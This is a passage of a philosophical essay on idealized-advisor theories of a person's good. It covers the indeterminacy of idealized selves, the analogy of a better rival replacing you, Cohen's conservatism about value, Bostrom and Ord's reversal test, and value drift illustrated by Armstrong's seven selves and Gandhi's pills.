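Another response is that the advisor doesn't have to be perfect. Sobel's argument, as gwern reconstructs it, assumes that the advisor must never make a mistake, and gwern objects that no ethical system could meet that standard. Someone who follows strict duties, for example, might misjudge whether it is wrong to reboot a computer that claims to be conscious. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing the lives in pairs and using points to break ties and resolve circular rankings. The result would be a little rough, but so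 are people's comparisons of ice creams.

This is a good answer if your idealized self's wishes are only evidence of your good. But on idealizing subjectivism those wishes determine your good, so a rough ranking has nothing to be inaccurate about. The subjectivist would do better to adopt a suggestion from a commenter on gwern's post, that some lives may be incomparable. That need not make the idea of a person's good unusable, just as we can use the word "bald" even though some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

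crazy88 and the co-author drop the idea that one self must live all the lives. They imagine many versions of you, extrapolated from different times in your life and along different paths, who meet as a parliament to vote and make trades. Nobody needs amnesia. But no member has lived every life, so each may misjudge the lives that the others know. The choice of members matters too, because if most of the paths would drive you insane, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad".

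Neither the parliament nor the points system clearly helps with Sobel's most disturbing worry. Your idealized self has known lives far better than yours, and may see your life as you would see your own after an accident that badly damaged your mind. It might conclude that you would be better off dead. Death is sometimes better for someone, but Sobel worries that the idealized self could reach this verdict about a contented person merely because the contrast is so great.

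A fully informed self would know about the contrast but might still be affected by it, since knowing about an effect doesn't always remove it. A gray square on a white page still looks too dark to people who understand the illusion. The idea that this self could allow for the contrast also causes trouble for a subjectivist, because to say that the idealized self undervalues your life, we need some idea of what your life is worth apart from what that self thinks.

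### Why a subjectivist would idealize

Enoch thinks subjectivists run into this trouble everywhere, because they aren't entitled to improve anyone's wishes. His watch analogy is part of a longer argument in *Why Idealize?* (2005), a dilemma that Sobel sets out in order to answer.

Subjectivists believe that things are good for you because you want them. If they go by your current wishes, their reason is obvious, since those wishes are yours, but they get the wrong answers. They have to say that a woman would benefit from marrying her high school sweetheart because she desperately wants to, even though the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. If they go by the wishes you would have after improvements, they get better answers, but they are correcting your wishes while denying that there is anything independent of wishes for them to be right about.

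Enoch argues that giving better answers isn't enough to justify idealizing, because with some ingenuity we could invent any number of theories that gave the right answers. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that idealizing matches what we already do, since we try to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch accepts that we do this, but thinks we do it because we believe, perhaps wrongly, that the thing's value is there to be discovered. He concedes that subjectivists can better justify idealizing if they admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value and keeping what they can of it. As Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit, so the concession covers most of the people Enoch was arguing against.

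Sobel's own answer goes further than his comparison with ice cream tasting. He says that if you want something because you have a false picture of it, your desire is not really for that thing as it is. The woman wants the marriage she has imagined, which she can't have. So anyone who believes that your good depends on what you want already has a reason to make sure you see the thing accurately, without appealing to an independent standard of value.

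Sobel also denies that your present wishes are more closely connected to you than your informed ones. You wouldn't feel alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because you had never tried it. People ask locals where to eat, and they don't normally reject the wishes they form after hearing the answer as alien to them. If every present wish counts, then so do the ones a person disowns, like Harriet's wish for her co-worker to suffer. Sobel adds that someone rigging a theory to give familiar answers wouldn't choose an advisor whose wishes are so hard to discover.

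Enoch wasn't satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Others have answered him differently. *Normative Reasons*, for example, compares value with color. Suppose that for something to be yellow is just for it to look yellow to people. We could still specify which people, and in what conditions, without believing that yellow exists apart from how things look. This seems right, and it means that idealizing is compatible with subjectivism. But we settled on daylight and normal eyesight because nearly everyone sees much the same colors under those conditions, and there are no equally obvious conditions for judging what is good for us.

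Donald Hubin avoids idealizing altogether. He counts only what you actually want for its own sake, and uses information only to find out what would bring it about. If you get what you thought you wanted and are disappointed, that is a sign you never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replies that this view also needs a justification, because Hubin has to explain why some of your present wishes count and others don't.

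Sobel's answer justifies giving the woman a true forecast of her marriage, but anyone who would also make her calmer, more consistent or less malicious needs another reason. His answer also depends on a kind of forecast that he argued in 1994 nobody could have. Sobel acknowledges that an idealization loses its rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee an accurate forecast, but he still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible ones available.

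### Too many idealized selves

Even with a good reason to idealize, we need to know which idealized self to consult. The problem of *indeterminacy* can be put as an argument:

1. If your idealized self's wishes determine what is valuable for you, something must settle which self that is.
2. Different procedures could turn you into different selves, all well informed and consistent, who disagree.
3. If subjectivism is true, no independent fact about value makes one of them right.
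4. So unless something about you singles out one of them, many questions about what is valuable for you have no answer.

Imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. You might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards you would say that you had found a more compelling way to live. The values you end up with depend on whether your idealization procedure includes the novel.

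You might distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could talk you into anything. But the novel would pass this test, because its effect depends on what is in it. The test would also count against your love of your home town, since you would love a different town if you had grown up there.

Sobel's demand for an accurate picture doesn't settle such cases either. Suppose a machine produces bliss, and people who spend time in it regularly come to think that nothing matters more. You can't know what the machine is like without trying it, so an accurate picture seems to require a visit. But the visit also changes your values, and you can't get the information without that change.

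The same thing can happen with whole lives. Greenie wants health, close relationships and interesting work, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. One well-informed version of her is a marine biologist, another a climate scientist in New York, and another an investment banker in Brussels who funds green technology. Another might be an eco-terrorist who finds the life thrilling and full of purpose. A subjectivist can't exclude the terrorist by saying that violence is wrong whatever Greenie wants. Both the terrorist and the biologist grew out of Greenie's own wishes, but the terrorist despises the biologist's comfortable life and the biologist is horrified by the terrorist.

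Information rules out some options, as when you learn that the gin is petrol. But it also adds options, because there are fruits, hobbies and careers that Greenie has never heard of and would love. The number of idealized selves also grows with time. crazy88 and their co-author cite Sobel's point that your outlook changes as you age, so today's idealized version of you may disagree with next year's.

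We could choose the self that keeps the most of Greenie's present wishes. But we would have to decide whether to count wishes by number, strength or how long she has had them, and several selves might still tie. It would also be odd to choose by her present wishes, since we idealized her because those wishes might be mistaken.

The selves could instead vote. In a Borda count with four careers, each self gives three points to its favorite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. Terrorism would probably lose, because most of the selves would rank it low. But Greenie could hardly work out the result, and if she learned it, she might not care. Rosati's objection still applies, now to the whole group of selves, because those who voted for the winner may have had reasons that contradict one another, and some of those reasons may mean nothing to her.

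A more attractive solution lets Greenie choose. She appoints one idealized self as her trustee, to look after her interests using its own judgment instead of taking her orders. Her ignorance caused the problem, but a poor choice does less harm when all the candidates are well informed. She also can't change trustees whenever the advice is inconvenient, because next week's candidates will be idealized versions of a Greenie who has already made a commitment, and they will have to take account of the downsides of breaking it. The weakness is that she has to understand the candidates well enough to choose, and Joe couldn't have understood galaxy Joe.

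### Picking the procedure

You would not need to choose among idealized selves if one procedure for producing them were clearly right. A subjectivist can look for that procedure in the facts, in your present attitudes or in your idealized attitudes.

What you would want once you knew everything may depend on the order in which you learned it, as Railton admitted. In ordinary life, you meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, read Seneca and make friends with her friends, and you end up with values you would never have had if you had met someone else. Full information also leaves your conflicts unresolved. Subjectivists usually hold that the facts you know now can't tell you what to want for its own sake, and it is hard to see why having all the facts would change that. You would still have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with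 a strong intuition, or whether to trust what you feel when calm over what you feel when angry.

*Your present attitudes* could decide these things, since you may already prefer calm to anger. But you may be as torn about how to reflect as you are about anything else. As with Harriet, a wish about your wishes is still only a wish. And if your present view of the right procedure settles the matter, that view can never be mistaken, yet some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them permanently ignorant. Most of us would also reconsider a procedure we had endorsed if we found it would make us give up something we cherish.

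If people choose a procedure for idealizing themselves that seems mistaken, we might say they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed. But that appeals to what their idealized selves would choose, and we already need a procedure to produce those selves. Requiring only that the resulting self approve of the procedure is far too weak a test. If you were brainwashed into caring only about paperclips, you would probably be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help. Even if ten copies of you thought for a thousand years and ten more reviewed every step, you could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who reviewed the reviewers.

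Reasonable ways of idealizing you might converge on similar values, in which case it wouldn't matter which we chose. Even if they don't, they might agree about a good deal. Hardly any plausible idealized version of you would want you to spend your life eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing those things would be a mistake. Such agreement gives your idealized selves a modest but useful authority. They lack that authority where they disagree, and they are likely to disagree on the questions where you most wanted their help.

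### Advisors you may ignore

These difficulties are serious if your idealized self has to set a pass-or-fail standard for your choices, but much less so if idealized selves are advisors and you decide which of them to listen to and how much.

One argument for this view is that copying an idealized self only works if that self can, at some point, choose without copying anybody. If you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you already have full information, then you should do whatever you would do in your current situation. That brings you no closer to a decision.

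The view also implies that a man who fears his idealized self would be a villain like Voldemort wouldn't have to accept the villain's values even if he were right. He would have learned what he would become under certain conditions, and he could reject that self along with the parts of him that led to it.

You can also trust advisors to different degrees. If a ghostly version of you could go anywhere, watch anyone and take as long as it liked, but wasn't much cleverer than you, you would have good reason to listen when it told you not to do something. If it then copied itself, redesigned its mind and founded a civilization, you might still wish it well, but you would have less and less reason to do as it said as its concerns became harder to follow.

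The drawback is that a choice guided by no standard looks arbitrary. Defenders can point out that choosing a career doesn't feel like choosing between two identical bales of hay, because you aren't indifferent between the options. But that doesn't explain how you could choose wrongly, which people facing such choices worry about.

Someone might still argue that deferring to reflection can't leave you worse off. If good procedures for reflection converge on one answer, you miss it by sticking to your own convictions. If they don't converge, every outcome has equal standing, so you lose nothing by deferring.

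The second half of this argument is wrong for anyone who already has firm convictions. Let *p* be the probability you give to convergence, *L* what you would lose by ignoring an answer on which good procedures converged, and *C* what you would lose by giving up your convictions for an arbitrary result. Deferring is the better bet only when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

The argument for a free bet assumes *C* is zero. That is roughly right for a person who wants to do good but has no settled view about, say, whether it is better for more people to exist. It is wrong for someone who has devoted her life to relieving suffering and would regard losing that aim as a disaster. If *C* is twice *L*, she should defer only if she thinks convergence is more than two-thirds likely.

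She has a particular reason to be wary. People often form such commitments because they see suffering they could do something about. Idealization procedures tend to involve unlimited time in a place where nobody is poor or ill and nothing is urgent. Someone reflecting there might never come to care as she does. She might think her idealized self had lost perspective, even if that self thought it had gained some.

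She can compromise by choosing a cautious procedure that helps her with the questions she finds open and leaves her firmest convictions alone. People who are very unsure of their values may also want a cautious procedure, since they would have little to judge by if it led them astray. But a procedure that protects a conviction also protects any mistake in it. If Betty had used one before she learned why she supported her cause, she would still support it.

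## The analogy of a rival who is better than you

Betty's cautious procedure would have protected a mistake, but people also hold on to things without being mistaken about them. Suppose a colleague is cleverer, kinder and better informed than you are, by your own standards. This rival would do your job better and be better for the person you love. You can admit all this and still not want the rival to replace you. If that reaction is reasonable, it may also be reasonable to react the same way to an idealized self, which improves on you by standards you accept.

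*I want to be replaced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view of similar cases. Bob is in a relationship with Alice, who realizes that she likes Chakresh better. Bob is conventionally expected to fight for her, and the essay predicts that everyone will end up unhappy if he does. The writer doesn't want to be Bob and hopes to welcome being replaced by a better partner, a better employee and a better future self, but admits that most of this hurts in the short term. A commenter adds that it makes sense to celebrate when a charitable organization turns you down for a job, because somebody else will do the work better without any effort from you.

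Four different conclusions might seem to follow from the fact that the rival is better:

- The rival's judgment is better evidence than yours.
- The rival's aims are better than yours.
- The rival's success is good for you.
- The rival may take your place.

### What the rival's merits establish

The conclusion about judgment is mostly right. If you and the rival disagree about how to treat a patient, and the rival knows more medicine and reasons more carefully, you should usually think you are more likely to be wrong. But the rival's advice on whether you should resign is unreliable, because the rival wants your job. Someone who is better informed in general may also know very little about the person you live with.

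A rival who is more knowledgeable and cleverer than you may not have better aims, because knowledge and cleverness help people get what they want without making it worth wanting. Kindness does affect what people aim at, so if the rival is also kinder than you and you admire kindness, you will probably admit that some of the rival's aims are better than yours. You still needn't adopt them all. If the rival is devoted to elderly parents, for example, you wouldn't improve yourself by neglecting your own parents to look after the rival's.

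Whether the rival's success is good for you depends on what you want. A nurse who wants her patients to recover gets more of what she wants if a better nurse takes over the ward. But a father who wants to teach his daughter to swim himself doesn't get that if a better coach teaches her, even though he also wants her to swim well. The commenter's advice suits people who want the work done and don't mind who does it, but few people love anyone in that way.

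The rival's merits are a reason to choose the rival, but they don't entitle the rival to your place. Somebody with the right to choose has to make that choice. Chakresh is allowed to be with Alice because she chooses him. If she preferred Bob, Chakresh would have no claim, however charming he was. An employer may likewise have the right to give your job to somebody better, subject to your contract, but the rival can't take the job until the employer gives it to them.

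### The idealized self as the rival

The case for trusting the judgment is stronger when it comes from your idealized self instead of a rival. Your idealized self knows your history first-hand, and it has no conflict of interest because it has no use for your salary. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about whether one mind could compare all your possible lives still apply.

The case for trusting the aims is weaker. We stipulated that the rival was kinder than you, but a procedure that adds only information and better reasoning doesn't guarantee a kinder self, and Railton accepted that A+ might want cruel things. We could add kindness to the procedure, but then the idealized self would have kinder aims because we chose them, and we couldn't claim that better information had made it kinder.

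The idealized self could "succeed" in two ways. First, you might get what it wants for you. According to ideal advisor theory, that is what your good consists in, so this kind of success is good for you almost by definition. Second, you might turn into the idealized self, and have its interests and affections instead of your own. This is much more like losing your place to a rival, and the theory doesn't imply that it would be good for you. For example, Lonnie-Plus can want Lonnie to drink clear fluids without wanting him to become Lonnie-Plus.

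An employer can give your job to a rival, and a partner can leave you for one, but you are the one living your life, and normally you also have the right to decide how it goes. Your idealized self's merits may give you good reasons to change, but the decision is still yours, just as Alice's decision is still hers however charming Chakresh is.

### A partner who would choose the rival

In a harder version of the case, your partner wants to stay with you but would choose the rival if fully informed. The extrapolated preference is now your partner's, and you would lose by it. Bob's situation was simpler because Alice already liked Chakresh better.

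Philosophers of love discuss a similar difficulty, which they call the trading-up problem. Lau (2021), in *Possessing Love's Reasons*, imagines that Amal has been on several dates with George and that things are getting serious. Her dating app gives her an upgrade, Super Tinder, which draws up highly accurate profiles from questionnaires and body scans. It matches her with Nayla, who seems to surpass George in intelligence, open-heartedness and moral virtue. Most people don't think Amal now has to love Nayla instead, but three plausible claims seem to imply that she does:

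1. You ought not to choose one option if you possess weightier reasons for choosing another.
2. You possess a reason as soon as you know the fact that provides it.
3. A person's good qualities are weighty reasons to love that person.

Lau rejects the claim that knowing a fact is enough to possess it as a reason. Lois is about to eat fish when the waiter tells her that it contains salmonella. A renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless, so she eats the fish. She knows about the salmonella, but she can't use it as a reason because she doesn't know that it counts against eating the fish. Amal is in a similar position after reading that Nayla is witty. To possess Nayla's wit as a reason for love, Amal would normally have to spend time with her and find out what kind of wit it is. Spending that time is partly up to Amal, and she may have good reasons not to.

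Lewis makes a similar point about music in *The aesthetics of coming to know someone*. You love an album for its vivacity, soulfulness and musicianship, and a reliable authority tells you that another band's album has more of all three. You might want to hear it, but you have no reason yet to care less about the one you know. Lewis thinks the trading-up problem arises only when we describe people in such coarse terms. The qualities that justify love are so detailed that you can learn them only by being in a relationship with the person.

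These replies work for Amal, who has read a profile, but not if your partner would choose the rival when *fully* informed, because full information would include whatever your partner could learn from years of living with the rival. Sobel counts what an experience is like among the relevant facts, and a defender of idealization who agrees with him has to include those years.

The rival has no shared past with your partner. Lau allows that shared history, shared projects and children can be reasons to love someone, or at least reasons to keep paying attention to what is lovable in them. On this account, a marriage vow is partly a promise about attention, since a couple who save their long private dinners for each other are unlikely to acquire equally strong reasons to love anyone else. Lewis reports that Niko Kolodny goes further and holds that a valuable relationship itself justifies the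 love. Your partner would still have these reasons with full information, and would see the history more clearly, along with everything the rival has to offer.

Grau, in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, uses a thought experiment to show how little we treat the people we love as bundles of qualities. A close friend is about to leave forever for a planet exactly like Earth, where she will live much as she does now, and an exact duplicate will take over her job and her place in your life. Most people would find this disturbing, although the duplicate has every quality the friend had. Grau then asks you to imagine being the one replaced. If your friend didn't mind, you would probably feel insulted and wonder whether she had ever loved you. These reactions are good evidence of how we love and hope to be loved, but Grau acknowledges that they don't yet show that the attachment is reasonable.

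A related problem is that people change over time. Lord's *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* describes a devoted couple, Ifrah and Italo. In old age Italo becomes secretive, irritable and reckless. Ifrah's love may fade, but it would be monstrous to say she isn't allowed to keep loving him once the qualities she fell for are gone. Yet she would be hurt to learn that Italo had loved her only for being a person, since any romantic rival is a person too. Lord therefore wants an account in which someone's qualities matter but love need not end when they change. In this account, everyone has a dignity that makes them lovable, and each person has it in a particular way, just as every red thing is a particular shade of red. This explains why Ifrah may keep loving Italo, but it also implies that a rival is lovable.

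A couple's shared history doesn't always outweigh a rival's advantages. Lau concedes that a high school senior from a small town might have to leave a bland girlfriend for someone better they meet at college. So your partner's idealized self might take full account of your years together and still be right that the rival would be the better choice.

A report that your idealized partner would choose the rival might also be wrong because of how the partner compared the two of you. *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison* (Jian, 2025) begins with Chad, who must choose between his marriage and a new relationship. He cherishes the marriage when he thinks about it on its own, but next to it the new relationship looks endearingly quirky, so he leaves. Once he no longer has the mundane marriage for contrast, the quirkiness loses its charm. Jian compares him to a snobbish buyer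 who thinks a Jaguar is expensive enough to impress people only because he is also considering a very cheap Kia. Chad's new partner seems better only while he is comparing. Before you trust the report, you would want to know whether the idealized partner judged you and the rival side by side or one at a time.

However, full information might solve this problem. Jian is concerned with people who don't foresee how they will feel after choosing, and grants that if Chad did foresee it, he could take it into account and stay. So Chad's case is a stronger objection to the comparisons your partner makes now than to those a fully informed partner would make.

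Even if a better-informed version of your partner would be right to choose the rival, your actual partner has chosen to stay with you, and the rival has no claim to your place. But that doesn't entitle you to do whatever you like to keep it. If your partner asked whether the rival was kind and you lied, you would be interfering with the very choice you rely on.

### Cohen's defense of existing things

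Commitment explains why your partner might stay, but not why you shouldn't welcome a better version of yourself. For that we need a reason to keep valuable things when we could replace them with better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping them. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

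*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes Cohen's example of a statue. Suppose you could make a slightly better statue, but only by destroying a fine one that already exists. If you did so happily, Cohen says, you would be treating the first statue as a mere vessel for aesthetic value, caring about the total value when you should have cared about the statue. If this is right, a person who is worth something can object to being replaced without denying that the replacement would be worth more. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, makes clear that this bias toward existing valuable things isn't absolute. A large enough improvement could therefore still justify the loss.

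Nebel agrees that we shouldn't care about a statue only for the value in it, but doubts that this is enough to support Cohen's conclusion. A pleasant sensation is good for its own sake, yet nobody has a reason to preserve it when a slightly better one is available. We don't have to keep sandcastles standing for as long as possible. Cohen's principle also protects whatever happens to exist now. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favorite examples of something worth preserving, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the fellows could reverse these changes the next day, Cohen would surely want them to, but his principle gives them some reason to preserve the record label and none to restore the old college.

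The same thing could happen to a person. If a pill had replaced your character yesterday, Cohen's principle would favor the new character, provided it had some value, and you would need another reason for wanting the old one back.

Samuel Scheffler bases the bias on our attitudes instead. As Nebel explains Scheffler's view, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value, and we can't be attached in this way to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This view suits the person who resists an idealized self, because it ties their reason to preserve something to what they care about now. It also gives Harriet no reason to preserve her malice, since she disowns her wish to see her co-worker suffer and the wish isn't worth valuing.

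Nebel proposes limiting the bias to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and basing it on concern for their good. This gives a strong reason not to replace one person with a happier one, but it is less useful as an argument against self-improvement. If Harriet would still be Harriet without her malice, concern for her good gives us no reason to want her to keep it, and may give us a reason to want her to lose it. This kind of conservatism supports you against the rival, but it supports you against your idealized self only if becoming that self would mean that you no longer existed.

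### The reversal test

One could suspect that Cohen is only making a common bias sound respectable. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its original drink with New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers objected, and the company brought the old formula back. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, says they opposed the withdrawal of the old drink and didn't dislike the new taste. New Coke was a rival that was better by the customers' own standards, but they still didn't want it to replace the old drink.

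In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the less reliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and 5.8 percent chose the reliable one. It is hard to believe that the two groups happened to have opposite needs.

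Bostrom and Ord devised their test for people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. They ask these people whether lowering it would be good. We can apply the same steps to someone who doesn't want to become as well informed as her idealized self:

1. She thinks that knowing much more would make her life worse.
2. We ask whether knowing less would make it better, and she says no.
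3. She therefore thinks that the amount she knows now is about the best amount for her. But that amount depends on accidents such as where she went to school and which books she came across, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had left her at the best point.
4. So she owes us an explanation of why this point is best. If she can't give one, we have reason to suspect that she favors it because it is where she already is.

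The same steps work for kindness, patience and clear reasoning. Some explanations pass the reversal test. Nebel mentions the cost of making a change, as when a country switches to the metric system, and uncertainty about what the alternative would be like. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Reversal test* entry, Bostrom and Ord accept that many people can meet the challenge. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlooked a way of meeting it and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believed.

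If you apply the test to your relationship, you'll find that you don't want your partner to leave you for somebody better or for somebody worse. You object because either change would end the relationship, not because you think your own degree of charm is the best one for a partner to have. *The reversal test*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the test is meant for changes along a continuous dimension. Swapping one person for another isn't that kind of change, so the test is a strong challenge to someone who refuses to know more or be kinder, but has little force against someone who refuses to be replaced. However, an improvement can be so large that it resembles a replacement, as galaxy Joe's did.

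A critic could reply that shared history is a *sunk cost*, an investment you can't recover. Many philosophers and economists think sunk costs give us no reason to continue with a project, and Nebel lists them among what critics regard as signs of bias. The criticism is fair if you stay in a miserable marriage only because you have already put ten years into it, but less fair if those years are part of what you love, just as a widow can treasure her husband's letters without hoping to recover anything.

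Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a large chocolate bar and then offered to exchange it. About 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord say the students may simply have become fond of their mugs and chocolate, which needn't be irrational. They don't accept this excuse from someone judging which outcome is better for everyone, because that person should do more than report a fondness. But when you wish to stay with your partner, you aren't claiming to make an impartial judgment.

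We also cannot assume that your idealized self would be free of the bias, since it might be as attached to your present life as you are. Nebel notes that economists find the bias even in people who seem to have all the relevant information, so giving someone all the facts may not remove it. We could specify that idealization removes it, but that would assume from the start that the bias is a mistake.

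### A pill that replaces your attachments

In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules defends the resistance without statues or a rival, using an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined being offered a pill that would change his tastes. He is happily married to Sam, and loves his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In St. Jules's version, the pill would make him lose interest in all of them and want only to read about science. He would be happier over his lifetime, and more of his desires would be satisfied. No one would be deceiving him, and he wouldn't want to change back.

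If a person's good is just lifetime satisfaction, Arneson should take the pill. St. Jules thinks it would be worse for him if he prefers to honor the attachments he has. St. Jules accepts that people are often wrong about their own good, and says they may misjudge the consequences, care too little about how they will feel later, or ignore some of their own feelings. In each case they give the wrong weight to attitudes they have or will have. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the passion for science, so he isn't neglecting anything he will ever feel.

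We can ask whether an extrapolated preference draws on attitudes the actual person has or will have. Lonnie's idealized self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that drinking milk will make Lonnie feel sick and that he will hate it. St. Jules can accept that advice because it draws on attitudes Lonnie will have. If Lonnie-Plus instead wanted him to abandon his friends for a passion he could acquire only by changing his character, the satisfactions of that passion would give Lonnie no reason to pursue it. On this view, the idealized self's authority depends on how well it understands the actual person's present and future attitudes.

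St. Jules calls the underlying theory a *preference-affecting view*. On this view, satisfying people's preferences is good, but creating new ones in order to satisfy them is neutral. This is plausible for Arneson, who already has a full life, but less plausible for someone who cares about almost nothing. If a lonely man could come to love music, most of us would think this good for him even if he had no wish to love it. Someone who holds the neutral view has to explain the benefit some other way, perhaps by pointing to his loneliness. St. Jules considers a compromise on which new satisfactions count, but a change has to bring a large gain to make up for lost attachments. He rejects it because it would still impose something on people that their own attitudes don't support. The compromise handles the lonely man better, and it resembles Cohen's view in allowing a big enough improvement to outweigh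 what is lost.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Unlike a rival, who might take your job, an ideal advisor gains nothing from your loss and, by definition, cares about what is good for you. It would be odd for Lonnie to resent Lonnie-Plus for knowing about dehydration, or for the losing squash player to think his calmer self wanted him off the court for selfish reasons.

Envy may explain some of the resistance too. It is unpleasant to be near someone who is better than you at the things you care about, and you might prefer to think you were defending a principle. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a man who feels inferior to an imagined future self who has everything he lacks. So you could envy your idealized self, even though it isn't another person and takes nothing from you.

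Envy can't explain all of the resistance. When Grau's friend leaves and a duplicate arrives, nobody has outdone you and you still have your place, but you would mind anyway. Arneson's example has no rival. These cases give less support to your resistance at work. If your only objection to a better nurse taking over your ward is that she is better, and you don't especially care about nursing these patients yourself, envy probably explains your resistance.

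The cases also differ because you would still be around to miss the job if the rival took it, whereas if you became your idealized self, that self would probably be content and nobody would be left to object. Arneson would be just as content after the pill, so this shouldn't reassure anyone very much, though the writer who wants to be replaced might find it reassuring.

The analogy still gives you a reason to resist replacement, but not to ignore advice. You can ask a better colleague how to treat a difficult patient without resigning. Similarly, you can let your idealized self correct you about how to care for the people and projects you love, and still refuse to exchange them for others it would find more rewarding. If it told you that your partner was allergic to the lilies you bring home, you would have no reason to resist. It would be harder to know what to do if it told you that your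 partner had been lying to you for years, because this would correct a mistake about the person you love and also give you a reason to leave.

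## Whether small approved changes can add up to one you would reject

Learning about the lilies would change only one of your habits. But if you took advice like that for long enough, you might end up very unlike the person who first asked for it, even though you had approved of every change. *Value drift* is gradual change in what a person cares about that the person never chose as a whole. An idealization procedure can also produce it if each improved self chooses the next improvement.

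### Seven versions of Armstrong

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, imagines this happening to himself. He aimed the story at Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, which has safeguards of its own, but he says he doesn't trust even his own extrapolated wishes. They might develop like this:

1. Armstrong 1, the actual man, wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts caring more about animals.
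3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals. He extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear boundary and seems arbitrary anyway, so he cares more about all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 has the same trouble with the boundary of life, because of viruses. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
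6. Armstrong 6 thinks the right observer could find beauty in anything, and makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 is in turmoil because animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong accepts that the self you hope to become might act well, but he doesn't trust that self's hopes about whom to become next, especially after several steps. He doesn't endorse the values of Armstrong 7, a later self, just because they grew out of his own, since torture could also make him accept any values. An imagined critic objects that torture is different because Armstrong would have chosen this path himself. Armstrong replies that now he knows where the path leads, he had better choose another, even if that means being less altruistic or learning less.

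Several commenters thought the later versions reasoned badly. The lack of a sharp boundary around sentience doesn't make all living things equally sentient. "Worthwhile" means much the same as "valuable", so Armstrong 5 has decided to value whatever is valuable. Someone who valued both rocks and deer could still rank them, just as a shopper who values both money and a better brand of cereal can choose between them. If each version is a clearer thinker than the last, Armstrong 5 should notice mistakes that Armstrong 1 would have noticed.

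Armstrong replied that the example was only illustrative, and invited one critic to substitute their own example of drift. That is fair, but it means the story shows only that such a drift is possible. He had admitted this in an earlier post, *CEV-inspired models*, where he said that a sequence ending in a wish for the death of the universe was no more credible than a prediction that everything would turn out well.

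Commenting on the story, Yudkowsky challenged readers to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. One commenter chose the first step, because it would be a surprising coincidence if someone who didn't know what he was doing got the first few right. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them. But the story could be worrying even if no single step was forbidden, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald.

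### Gandhi and the pills

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an online essay, tells a related story. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. The person then offers him the same amount to take a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to kill. With 99 percent of his reluctance left, he would still be a pacifist, and the money might save lives, so he accepts.

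Suppose Gandhi would take five pills because he is sure that he would still live as a pacifist with 95 percent of his reluctance to murder. The 95-percent Gandhi then decides about the sixth pill, and since he cares a little less about pacifism, he thinks that going down to 90 percent would be no disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor who is five points less reluctant, a hundred pills will leave him with $100 million and no reluctance at all.

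The essay recommends a fence, meaning a limit set in advance. Before taking any pills, Gandhi could swear to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but a fence can work anywhere if the later Gandhi can't move it. He will want to replace it with one at 90 percent. People use the same method against ordinary temptation. Someone playing a computer game at midnight can always justify ten more minutes, so he does better to treat the choice as stopping now or playing all night.

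Gandhi is selling something he values and knows which direction is worse, whereas Armstrong's versions believe that every step is an improvement. To Armstrong 2, an oath to change no further would look like a promise to remain less good than he could be. He might reasonably ask why he should keep it, and "because you will be tempted" is a weak answer if he is tempted by an argument he thinks is sound.

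### How much survives six changes

Suppose Armstrong 1 has a verdict on each of 100 questions, and each of the six changes keeps 90 percent of the verdicts it inherits. The number of original verdicts that survive is

100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 53.

Each version agrees with the one before it on 90 questions out of 100, so each looks similar to the last. But Armstrong 7 has lost almost half of the verdicts that Armstrong 1 began with, and after one more change, fewer than half would remain.

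This assumes that each change revises original and newer verdicts at the same rate, and that no change restores a verdict that an earlier one replaced. If all six changes revised the same ten verdicts, 90 of the originals would remain. If each change revised a different ten of the originals, only 40 would remain.

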